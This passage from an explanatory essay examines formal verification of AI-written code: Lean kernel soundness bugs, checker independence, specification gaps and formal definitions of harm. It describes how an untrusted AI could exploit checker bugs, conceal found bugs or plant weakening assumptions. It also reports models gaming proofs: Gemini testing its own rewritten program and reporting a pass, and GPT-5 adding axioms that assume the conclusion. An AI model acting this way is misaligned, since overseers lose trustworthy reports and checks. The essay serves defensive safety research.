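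The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for nearly a century. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

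Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, explained what happened in a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When Lean's kernel processed a certain complicated kind of data type, it failed to check one of the expressions involved. Nanoda did check that expression, but an unrelated bug caused it to accept an ill-formed one. The proof put an expression that the old version of nanoda would wrongly accept in the place that Lean's kernel didn't check.

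Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source files, would have caught the faulty expression, but the proof bypassed the front end by sending the definition straight to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator gave no protection either, because the error was in the proof itself and survived the export. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof, since Bailey's project had fixed its own bug a week before anyone reported Lean's.

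Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. The LessWrong post says he used the bug "cheekily" in launching his company, and that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the trick.

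The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve changes to make the kernel safer, including the two from July. Five of the twelve fixed soundness bugs and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the bugs, including the one Kumar used, affected people who relied on comparator with Lean's kernel alone.

Before relying on a proof checker, a developer could have an AI search it for bugs. But if the AI reports none, the checker may still have bugs that the AI missed or, if it is misaligned, found and didn't report.

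People also found errors outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one that the company came across while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and trust the answer, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. One of Lean's text-handling functions gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition required. This mismatch is enough to derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem, in a few lines. Lean's list of the axioms used showed that the proof depended on the compiler, so a receiver who checked it would have been warned. Comparator can't check proofs that rely on compiled code, so receivers who need that level of checking have to do without them.

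### Two checkers and one in a trillion

It seems natural to run two checkers and accept only what both accept. Suppose each wrongly accepts one input in a million. The chance that both accept a given bad input is

*P(A errs and B errs) = P(A errs) × P(B errs, given that A errs).*

If the errors are independent, the second factor is also one in a million and the product is one in a trillion. If B shares one in ten of A's errors, the second factor is 0.1 and the product is one in ten million, which is 100,000 times as large. If B's programmers copied the faulty code from A, the second factor for that fault is 1 and B adds no protection against it.

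Lean4lean, a third Lean checker, had the same bug as Lean's kernel in July because its code for handling these data types is a port of the official code. Programmers who don't copy code are still likely to have trouble with the same difficult parts of the logic.

A worse problem with the one-in-a-trillion figure is that a hostile generator chooses its inputs. If one in a trillion of the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible 100-symbol strings fooled both checkers, there would still be about 10¹⁵⁸ such strings, and the generator needs only one. Finding one by blind guessing would take around a trillion attempts on average, but a generator that can read both checkers' source code doesn't have to guess blindly.

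A second checker still makes the attacker's job harder, because a single step has to fool both checkers. If a proof exploited Lean's bug in one step and nanoda's bug in another, each checker would reject the step aimed at the other. Kumar's proof fooled both because Lean's kernel ignored the expression altogether, so its author could tailor the expression to nanoda. Many other pairs of bugs would be harder to combine.

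Nobody can turn that extra difficulty into a probability, because it depends on how good the generator is at finding bugs. That is hard to know for an AI more capable than the people testing it.

### More kernels

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. The organisation behind Lean has promised to invest in more independent implementations. Comparator can now run nanoda alongside the official kernel.

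Lean's developers and others also test kernels against one another in a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena. Its entry *Test "nested-unused-param"* turns the July bug into a case that every kernel must reject. Another entry, *Checker "kiota"*, describes a kernel that its author wrote from scratch in Rust. That kernel gave no wrong answers, though it declined five of the tests. It checked mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 37 minutes, so running an additional kernel takes little time compared with most other safety work.

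The number of kernels that accept a proof can be misleading, though, because some kernels share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that sonanoda correctly rejected all 49 bad proofs in the test set, but sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda and may have inherited its undiscovered bugs. Passing a public test also shows mainly that a kernel handles errors people already know about.

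If every kernel must accept a proof, one correct kernel is enough to stop a false one, and the receiver needn't know which kernel is correct. The independence claim then requires only that no single text can exploit errors in all the kernels at once, which is much weaker than requiring each kernel to be sound. It is still an assumption about software, and it gets harder to defend as generators get better at finding bugs. Requiring agreement also makes the checker less useful, because any one kernel can block a valid proof.

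### Less code in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, questions whether so much should be in the kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic, he discusses the Collatz case and says he isn't gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and another could turn up tomorrow.

The kernels of Lean and Rocq have built-in rules for *inductive types*, which are data types, such as lists and trees, defined by listing the ways to construct their values. The kernels also evaluate recursive functions on these types. The rules are intricate, and the July bug was in one of their more obscure parts. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic, is about 500 lines long and has no such rules. Code outside the kernel constructs inductive types from more basic notions and has to prove each property it needs, so, as in other LCF-style systems,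 a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem.

This approach would have ruled out the particular mistake in Lean's kernel, and 500 lines is short enough for several people to read closely. But 500 lines can still contain a mistake, and a small kernel depends on the same compiler and chip as a large one. Moving Lean's enormous library to a simpler logic would also take a lot of work. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, has begun work on a compromise that translates inductive types into simpler ones. A verified kernel for a simpler logic could then check the results, and mathematicians could keep writing Lean as before.

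### Proving the checker correct

A checker is a program, so someone can try to prove it sound. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) takes this approach to Lean. Its checker can check all of mathlib and is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro wrote it in Lean, so he could also state theorems about it in Lean, and he has proved parts of it correct. Those parts did not include the code with the July bug, which involved nested inductive types. These are among the last parts the project still has to formalise. This is some evidence in favour of verification, since anyone trying to finish the proof would probably have got stuck at the missing check.

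Kumar helped build a more complete example, Candle, which is a version of HOL Light. Its machine code has been proved, using a different proof assistant, to produce only theorems that are valid in its logic. Because the proof is about the machine code, a compiler error would be noticed, and Thompson's trick would have to corrupt the tools behind the proof instead.

Somebody still has to trust the second proof assistant, but that trust is much easier to justify. The second assistant has to check only one proof correctly, and the people who wrote that proof were trying to make it valid, so they would have hit a bug only by accident. Ordinary error rates are a reasonable guide to that risk because no adversary chose the proof. Once verified, the first checker can handle any number of hostile texts.

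That argument depends on trusting whoever wrote the proof. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote both the verified checkers and the proofs that they work. If those agents' alignment is unknown, their proof of the checker is also untrusted, and the second proof assistant still has to withstand hostile input. A developer who wants the full benefit should have people write the proof of the checker, or at least have several unrelated kernels check it.

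A verified checker comes closer than the other available remedies to restoring the independence claim. Its soundness no longer depends on programmers having anticipated every strange input, but it still depends on a consistent logic, a correct formal description of that logic, and a chip that behaves as the proof assumes. The receiver should also keep the checker isolated, because verifying it is of no use if the generator can replace it.

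### Whether people would notice

If a false proof passes the automated checks, an expert may still spot it, as Wang Jingting did in 2025. The LessWrong post about soundness bugs is a bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, on how long that would take. Max wins $256 for charity if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a claimed significant result passes comparator and experienced Lean users need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement counts as a flaw.

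Max expects reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat at Lean, as it has in many other settings. He notes that it isn't clear whether OpenAI's models found all the Lean bugs the company has reported by deliberately searching for them, or found some by cheating in training. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for a living, also expects models to cheat, but he is betting that people will catch them quickly. The exported proof is inert data that experts can inspect in many ways, and an exploit usually looks strange in at least one of them. For example, converting the faulty definition from the Collatz proof back into ordinary source code immediately produces an error.

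Thomas may well be right about a claimed mathematical breakthrough, because it would attract many suspicious experts. A routine safety proof for the next version of a drug pump's software would attract none, and its receiver would probably want to act on it in less than 48 hours. Relying on experts to notice problems also removes much of the appeal of the independence claim, because the receiver would again depend on people to outwit the proof's author.

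## How a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe

Even if the hospital had a perfect proof checker, an accepted proof would establish only that the drug pump meets its specification. Patients' safety also depends on what the hospital required in that specification.

### What a specification can express

Most formal specifications describe *runs*. A run is the full sequence of a system's inputs and outputs from the moment it starts. Three kinds of specification are common, and they differ in the evidence needed to show that a system has violated them.

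A *safety property*, in the technical sense, requires that something bad never happens. The pump's limit is an example. If dₜ is the dose the code commands in minute t, the limit is

*for every t: dₜ₋₅₉ + … + dₜ ≤ 10 ml*

If the pump breaks this rule, it does so at a particular minute, and nothing it does later can undo that. This is why induction works so well for safety properties. To prove that the pump never breaks the rule, we only need to show that no minute can be the first in which it does.

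A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. If rₜ is the amount requested in minute t, the hospital might want every request to lead to some drug sooner or later:

*for every t: if rₜ > 0, then dₛ > 0 for some s ≥ t*

No finite record can show that the pump has broken this rule, because the dose might still come. A pump could therefore satisfy the rule by delivering the drug a year late. Adding a deadline rules out such a delay and turns the rule into a safety property. The pump code from the earlier example fails the rule even without a deadline. If a nurse makes a single request when the hour's allowance is used up, the code commands no dose and discards the request.

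A *hyperproperty* compares several runs. Suppose the pump sends usage data to its manufacturer, and the hospital wants no patient's diagnosis to influence what it sends. For a program that makes no random choices, the requirement is

*for all runs a and b: if a and b have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs*

A single run can't show whether a different diagnosis would have changed the message, so the proof has to consider pairs of runs. The proof also covers only the outputs included in the model. If the diagnosis affects how long the pump takes to send the message, and the model leaves out timing, an eavesdropper could learn something about the patient despite a valid proof.

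Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, to cover all of these as well as statements about probabilities or about what would have happened otherwise. They exclude requirements with no upper limit, such as "do as much good as possible", because they want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely and gain nothing by pushing further.

### Eight grades of specification

Volumes, requests and messages are easy to define, but harm is much harder, and it is unclear whether anyone can define it formally. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The last column applies their grades to the pump as an illustration.

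| Level | Where the specification comes from | What it might be for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | The hospital just installs the pump |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates safety | Nurses watch the pump and rate it |
| 2 | People write it in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets it | "Never give a dangerous dose" |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | At most 10 ml in any 60 minutes |
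| 4 | A logical formula relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | No further doses if a network classifies the patient as sedated |
| 5 | AI writes the parts and people audit all of them | AI drafts rules for each drug and pharmacists check them |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties, with great effort | A full formal account of safe infusion |
| 7 | It encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same, since it would cover the pump along with everything else |

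The ranking assumes that each specification succeeds ("if it succeeded"), so an accurate 10 ml limit may protect patients better than an ambitious Level 6 specification with a mistake in it. The ranking also puts specifications that AI has written and people have audited above simple rules that people wrote themselves, so the quality of the audit is very important.

### What the 10 ml limit leaves out

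The hospital's limit is clear, and the AI has proved that its code obeys it. The same limit permits all of the following:

- *All 10 ml in one minute.* If a nurse requests 10 ml when no drug has flowed for an hour, the code commands the whole amount at once. For some drugs that could be fatal even when the same amount over an hour would be harmless.
- *No drug at all.* Code that always commands zero obeys the limit, and the proof is one line long.
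- *Any drug.* The formula is about millilitres. It is just as true when somebody has loaded the wrong drug, or the right one at ten times the usual concentration.

The hospital could address the first problem by adding a limit per minute. The second requires a minimum, which may conflict with the maximum. If the hospital requires the pump to meet every request in full within five minutes, no code can satisfy both rules once a nurse requests 12 ml. Someone would soon notice that conflict, because nobody could prove that any code meets the specification. A conflict among the assumptions is more dangerous, because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything.

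No rule about volumes can solve the third problem. The model has to include the drug's identity and concentration, so the pump needs a way to detect them, and the proof then depends on the detector.

### lean-zip

Something similar happened to software that AI agents had verified in 2026. Ten agents working autonomously wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved results about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is

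*for all data under 1 gigabyte and every compression level: decompress(compress(data)) = data*

If the machine works properly, compressing and decompressing such data with lean-zip will never damage it. But the theorem alone would also be true of a program that copied the data without making it smaller. It also covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, whereas an attacker would send a file that no compressor had produced.

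*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes such an attack. Claude, an AI agent, was given the code without its theorems and documentation, because it might have given up early if it knew the software was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that repeatedly feed software altered inputs to try to make it fail. In about 19 hours, they ran the code almost 106 million times and found four inputs that crashed it. None of the crashes came from a memory error in the verified code, but Claude found two bugs elsewhere.

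The first bug let an attacker crash the program, which is called a denial of service. A ZIP archive includes a header that gives the size of its compressed data. lean-zip's archive reader requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. The agents had not proved any theorems about the archive reader, so the bug did not contradict their proofs.

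The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it needs 24 bytes for bookkeeping. But 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime would reserve 23 bytes and then try to read far more data into them, overwriting the memory beyond them. A 156-byte archive could again trigger the bug. It affected every version of Lean 4 until then, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

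A theorem about the archive reader could have ruled out the first bug, but no theorem about lean-zip's own code would have ruled out the second, because such theorems assume the runtime is correct. The post reasonably treats the overall result as good news for verification, since the verified code withstood an attack that would probably have found many errors in ordinary C. It compares lean-zip with CompCert, a verified C compiler. Researchers who tested CompCert found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

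lean-zip's agents presumably left the archive reader unverified because nobody had asked them to do otherwise. If they had wanted to leave a way in for an attacker, it would have been a very good place to put one.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

The gap in lean-zip's proofs was in a part that nobody had verified. The KRACK attack of 2017 exploited a problem that researchers had missed despite verifying both of the relevant parts.

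WPA2 was the standard that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks at the time. In its *four-way handshake*, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key, which they then use to encrypt data. For each packet, the device combines the key with a packet number to generate a string of random-looking bits, the *keystream*, and adds it to the message bit by bit. The packet number starts at zero and goes up each time, so the keystream is always new.

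It has to be new because of some simple arithmetic. Let ⊕ stand for adding bits without carrying, so that adding the same bits twice cancels them out. If a device encrypts messages m₁ and m₂ with the same keystream k, then

*(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂*

An eavesdropper who adds the two encrypted messages together removes the keystream. If the eavesdropper can guess one of the messages, the other follows.

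In 2005 researchers proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays them. Others proved that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had found an attack other than guessing passwords in more than a decade.

Mathy Vanhoef found a flaw in the Wi-Fi handshake while rereading code he had already inspected many times. He noticed an instruction that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the device ran it twice. The device installs the key when it receives the third handshake message, then sends an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement is lost, the access point resends the third message. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets the packet number to zero, so it reuses keystream. An attacker can cause this by blocking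 the acknowledgement. Worse, some Linux and Android devices installed an all-zero key.

Both theorems were still true. The attacker never learned the key, as the handshake's proof guaranteed, and the encryption proof didn't apply because its condition about packet numbers no longer held. Connecting the two would have required a proof that a device never resets its packet numbers while keeping the same key, but the formal model of the handshake did not represent when a device installs a key. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concludes that apparently nobody had looked closely at how the parts fitted together. He blames the difficulty of analysing large protocols and a standard that was hard to obtain and did not formally describe the handshake's states. A commenter on the post disagrees that combining the proofs would have been hard, and thinks the bug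 would have been found if the standards body had insisted on a combined proof.

Researchers later built a model of WPA2 in which an attacker could exploit repeated packet numbers. They found the attacks in the model and proved that certain countermeasures stop them. Formal methods could therefore handle the problem once someone thought to include it in the model.

### Generators that search for gaps

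For more than a decade, the gap in WPA2 did little damage, as far as is known, because nobody was aware of it. Gaps in a specification are less likely to do so little damage when the system's author benefits from them.

*Goodhart's law*, from economics, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to specifications. A formal stand-in for harm may match human judgement well in normal situations and then fail badly when a capable system optimises against it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

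This can happen without any malice. Suppose the hospital set the pump's limit at 10 ml an hour because its records showed that patients who received less than that did well. They did well partly because nurses spread the doses out. The hospital then trains an AI to relieve pain as quickly as possible within the limit, and the AI learns to give all 10 ml in the first minute, which nurses had never done. The hourly total was a good sign of safety only while nurses chose the doses.

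Requiring a specification to be fully satisfiable doesn't prevent this. The AI gains nothing by staying further below 10 ml than it has to, but pursuing its other goal still takes it up to the limit.

A hostile AI generating the program would deliberately look for gaps in the specification. The proof-carrying arrangement helps it, because the receiver has to publish the specification before anyone can write a proof, which lets the AI see which harms the specification fails to rule out. The danger then depends mainly on whether the AI can find a harmful program that meets the specification, whereas with a careless programmer it depends on what proportion of the programs that meet the specification are harmful.

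### Erring on the side of caution

One reply is to make the specification *conservative*, so that it permits only clearly safe behaviour and forbids much that would probably be fine. The hospital could allow 2 ml an hour and no more than 0.1 ml a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much more drastic version, in which an AI has no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it.

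A conservative specification only has to stay within the safe region, so it doesn't need to describe the exact boundary between safe and unsafe behavior, which may be impossible to describe. But it also rules out any useful behavior that lies between the specification and that boundary. For example, a patient who needs 6 ml an hour gets 2 ml, and an AI that can't influence the world can do little useful work.

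The method is most convincing where doing nothing is safe. If a DNA synthesiser refuses a harmless sequence, a researcher loses some time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with such tasks, for example building a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens or a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. With a pump that supplies a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure up, stopping could be as deadly as an overdose, so there may be no setting that is always safe.

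It also helps to write the specification for the whole system instead of each part, because the requirements are easier to state and closer to what people care about. Nobody can say formally what it means for a self-driving car's vision software to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but people can require the car to keep a certain distance from anything in its path. However, a cautious specification protects only against dangers that somebody has accounted for, so lowering the hourly limit to 2 ml does not prevent harm from the wrong drug.

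### Who writes the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specification, with AGI helping to ensure that it includes every property they want.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI help more with drafting specifications. It could suggest them, criticise those that people propose, and find cases where two candidates give different results. Language models could also write world models as programs that assign probabilities to outcomes, which experts would audit. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose replacing old, buggy software with verified versions. An AI would infer from the old code what its programmers had intended. If that code has an unnoticed flaw, the AI would have to decide whether the behaviour was intended.

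An AI that has read every report of a pump accident would probably think of dangers that the hospital missed when writing its specification. But relying on this help makes the AI's alignment matter again. A checker can compare a proof with the rules of logic, but it can't compare a specification with what people want, because no complete record of that exists. If the hospital asks the AI whether the specification leaves anything out and the AI says no, the hospital can't check that answer mechanically. A misaligned AI could earn the hospital's trust by listing twenty real dangers while deliberately leaving out another.

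Some kinds of help are safer than others. A safety theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, the system meets the requirements". Suppose people have written both parts and an AI proposes additions:

- *An extra requirement* can't weaken what people wrote. A system that meets the old requirements and a new one still meets the old ones.
- *An extra assumption* can weaken it, because the theorem no longer covers any situation in which the assumption fails. An AI could add "no nurse requests more than 1 ml at a time", and its code could then do anything at all when a nurse requests 2 ml.

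So a cautious hospital might let an AI propose requirements fairly freely but scrutinise any assumptions. The world model consists largely of assumptions, so letting an untrusted AI write it is risky. Definitions need the same scrutiny, since changing what "dose" means changes every rule that uses the word. Even extra requirements can do harm indirectly. If the AI adds a rule that the pump must command at least 9 ml every hour, the 10 ml limit still holds, but the new rule excludes most of the safe programs.

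### Statements that change in translation

An AI can also alter a specification while translating it from ordinary language into a formal one, a task that researchers call *autoformalisation*. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. The original statement is that every continuous function on a compact set (for example, an interval including its endpoints) attains its maximum. Three Lean versions look equally plausible:

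1. The first is correct.
2. The second leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. That makes it false, because an empty set contains no point at which a function could reach a maximum.
3. The third requires only that for each point in the set there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is true of any function, because one can choose the same point twice.

According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current translation software accepts all three. The second would cause trouble for anyone trying to prove it, so people would have a chance to notice the problem. The third has a very short proof, and a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it might mistake it for the real theorem.

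Some of these errors come from Lean's own conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers can't go below zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 is 0. If an AI used natural numbers to translate the rule "the remaining allowance, 10 minus the total, is never negative", the translated rule would be true of every pump, even one that had given a patient 50 ml.

Mistakes in formal statements are common even in well-known collections of problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on roughly 10,000 formal statements from five sets of test problems and their variants, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software certified an error, such as a counterexample to the statement or a set of assumptions that nothing could satisfy. Many of the sets are copies of one another, so these figures don't give an error rate. One problem in the collection CombiBench had an assumption that nothing could meet, which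 made the theorem trivial. Many of these statements were written or reviewed by people who had no reason to sabotage them.

Another weakness of AI translators is that they tend to correct errors in what they translate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and Lean wouldn't accept the translation until the system had corrected the slip. The system had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

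*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, describes an early version of Google's Gemini that was asked to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that the program had passed. The post also warns about accidentally trivial proofs, such as a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behaviour, but only by assuming that the program eventually stops.

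Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, considers it particularly insidious when a language model replaces a problem with an easier one without proving the two equivalent. He prefers models that display their reasoning because he can see how they interpreted his question. His evidence is anecdotal and relies partly on the LessWrong post, so it shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

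### Whether models cheat on purpose

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for the problem systematically by giving 303 logic puzzles in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms, translate the conclusion into a theorem, and prove the theorem or its negation. Lean would have let a model add the conclusion as an axiom.

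In one experiment, each model translated the problem and attempted the proof in a single pass. The researchers told it to prove that the conclusion was true and, separately, that it was false. A faithful translation should permit at most one of these proofs. Sometimes they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic cheating.

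Splitting the work into two stages turned out worse. A model first wrote the axioms and theorem, then received them back with instructions to prove the theorem without changing anything. GPT-5 invented new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Another AI helped review 105 of these and classified 59 as cases where GPT-5 had assumed the conclusion. This tended to happen after a real attempt at the proof had failed.

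DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first. In one puzzle, it wrote in its reasoning that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading. In another, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the AI judge did not detect the change.

A receiver could easily catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the two stages. Comparator, the Lean tool for untrusted proofs, would also catch them, but it would miss DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations because the wrong statement would already be in the trusted file.

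The lack of systematic cheating in the first experiment is encouraging, but the experiment covered only two models from 2025, neither trained on this task. DeepSeek's prover learned to exploit a bug in Lean because training rewarded it for accepted proofs. A model rewarded for proving its own translations would be under similar pressure to mistranslate. One suggestion from Dalrymple and colleagues is close to this. They would train a translator on statements that a prover has proved and that are as useful in further proofs as the originals. The usefulness condition should filter out many trivial statements, but perhaps not one that is subtly too weak.

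### Testing the specification itself

Before relying on a specification, people can prove things about it. For the pump, useful sanity checks include:

- There is a sequence of requests that meets the precondition, so the theorem isn't vacuous.
- A pump that the hospital considers good satisfies the specification.
- Pumps that the hospital considers bad violate it. These could include the one that looks back 58 minutes instead of 59, one that gives everything in the first minute, and one that never gives anything.

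The last check would have immediately exposed two of the three gaps in the 10 ml limit. An untrusted AI can write the proofs as long as people choose the examples.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a related check on mathematical problems with a single correct answer. If a prover can prove two different answers correct, the formal statement must be wrong. This check flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol translated and 5.4% of the statements from a group of open-weight models. These are not total error rates, because a wrong translation can still have only one provable answer. *FaithformBench* (2026) extends the idea of faithful translation to invalid reasoning, which allows another check. If a reasoning step is wrong but Lean can prove its translation, the translator has changed the step.

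Comparing rival specifications is more ambitious. Two teams could each write a formal specification of what the hospital wants, then ask an AI whether the two are equivalent. Suppose one team limits the pump to 10 ml in any 60 consecutive minutes and the other to 10 ml in each clock hour. A pump that gives 10 ml at 1:59 and another 10 ml at 2:00 meets the second rule but breaks the first. If the AI finds this example, anyone can check it and ask a doctor which rule is right. If the AI instead claims that the specifications are equivalent, the hospital can demand a proof. Nobody has to trust the AI in either case, so the independence claim applies fully here.

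The comparison can't reveal anything that both teams left out. If neither team thought about which drug was in the pump, a proof that their specifications are equivalent would be valid but would give too much reassurance. Sanity checks have the same limit, because they cover only the bad pumps that somebody has imagined. People could have run many such checks on the model of the WPA2 handshake without discovering that it didn't represent key installation.

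The remaining option is for people to audit the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The round-trip theorem in lean-zip is only a few lines long, though reading it properly also means reading the definitions behind it. According to the LessWrong post, a specification that covers the compiler, the chip or the physics of a nuclear reactor has to be far longer, and reviewing it may be as hard as reviewing the code would have been. Moving from a simple limit to a comprehensive specification therefore makes omissions less likely but errors harder to spot.

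The post still describes the programme as worth pursuing, and lists better ways of drawing out and validating specifications among its main needs. One commenter on the post writes his top-level theorem statements with as little AI assistance as he can, so that any mistakes in them will be his own and, he hopes, random. That prevents an AI from planting an error in the statement, but an AI that reads the finished statement can still look for his accidental errors.

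## Whether harm to people can be defined formally

The drug pump's specification sets a limit in millilitres, but the hospital wants patients to come to no harm. It would be better to state that aim directly and have the AI prove that its code harms nobody, but someone would first have to define harm precisely enough for a proof checker.

### Resisting attack and threatening nobody

Programmers already prove that software resists attack. Such a proof covers every message an attacker could send, but it concerns only the program's own behaviour, such as never revealing its key or writing outside its memory. Proving that the program is no threat to anything else is much harder.

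In a 2024 online exchange with Omohundro, a commenter who supports proof-carrying code described a case that they could not see how anyone would rule out in a formal specification. A program sends a series of requests to somebody else's database server. Each request is innocuous on its own, but the server runs an old version of its software, and this particular series triggers a bug that nobody has discovered.

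A specification of the program alone cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the program sends the same requests to a server with the bug and to one without it, the specification must treat both cases the same, so it either allows the damage or forbids harmless requests. To distinguish the two cases, it would have to include the code of the server and of every other system the program might reach. Forbidding the program to affect anything would also prevent the damage, but it would make the program useless.

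The problem disappears for any server whose owner has proved that it withstands every possible request. Omohundro favours this approach, and said in the same exchange that he aims to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. The approach requires a proof about the potential victim, which is reasonable for databases because engineers can rewrite a database until it meets a specification. Nobody can redesign a human body that way, so a proof that something won't hurt people has to include a description of what hurts them.

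### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

A patient who dies after treatment might have died anyway, so the death alone does not show that the treatment harmed them. The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm therefore defines an action as harmful to someone if that person would have been better off without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. It requires a *causal model*, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes, so that one can change an action and work out what would have followed. It also requires a *utility* U, a number for how good each outcome is for the person, and a *default action* to compare with. In simplified form, the harm done by action a, when it led to outcome y, is

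*h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* would have followed the default, given a and y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))*

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default might have produced. The formula measures how much better off the person would have been under the default, on average. Cases in which the default would have been worse contribute zero, because they count as benefits instead.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% under both treatments.

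Richens and colleagues model the patients with three independent traits. Half are robust, meaning that they would survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Out of 100 patients:

| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 24 | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6 | Lives | Lives | Dies |
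| Yes | Yes | No | 16 | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| No | No | No | 24 | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| No | No | Yes | 6 | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| No | Yes | No | 16 | Dies | Dies | Lives |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | Dies | Dies | Dies |

Let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because the 20 patients who die would also have died untreated. It saves 30 patients who would otherwise have died. Treatment 2 saves 40 but harms the 10 robust patients with the allergy. Benefit minus harm is therefore 30 for both, which matches the rise in survivors from 50 to 80. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. They also report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, which survival rates alone can't explain.

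So a specification that refers only to actions and their outcomes will miss some harm. Richens and colleagues prove that this problem affects any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that a system pursuing such an objective chooses a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and done less harm. Harm is defined by comparing runs, as are the hyperproperties used to protect a patient's privacy, but with harm one of the runs never takes place.

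### Causing an outcome below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also use causal models, but their default is a level of well-being, d, instead of an action. An action x harms a person if it leads to an outcome o and both of these conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
2. There is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

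The harm is *strict* if, in addition, x′ would not really have led to anything worse than o.

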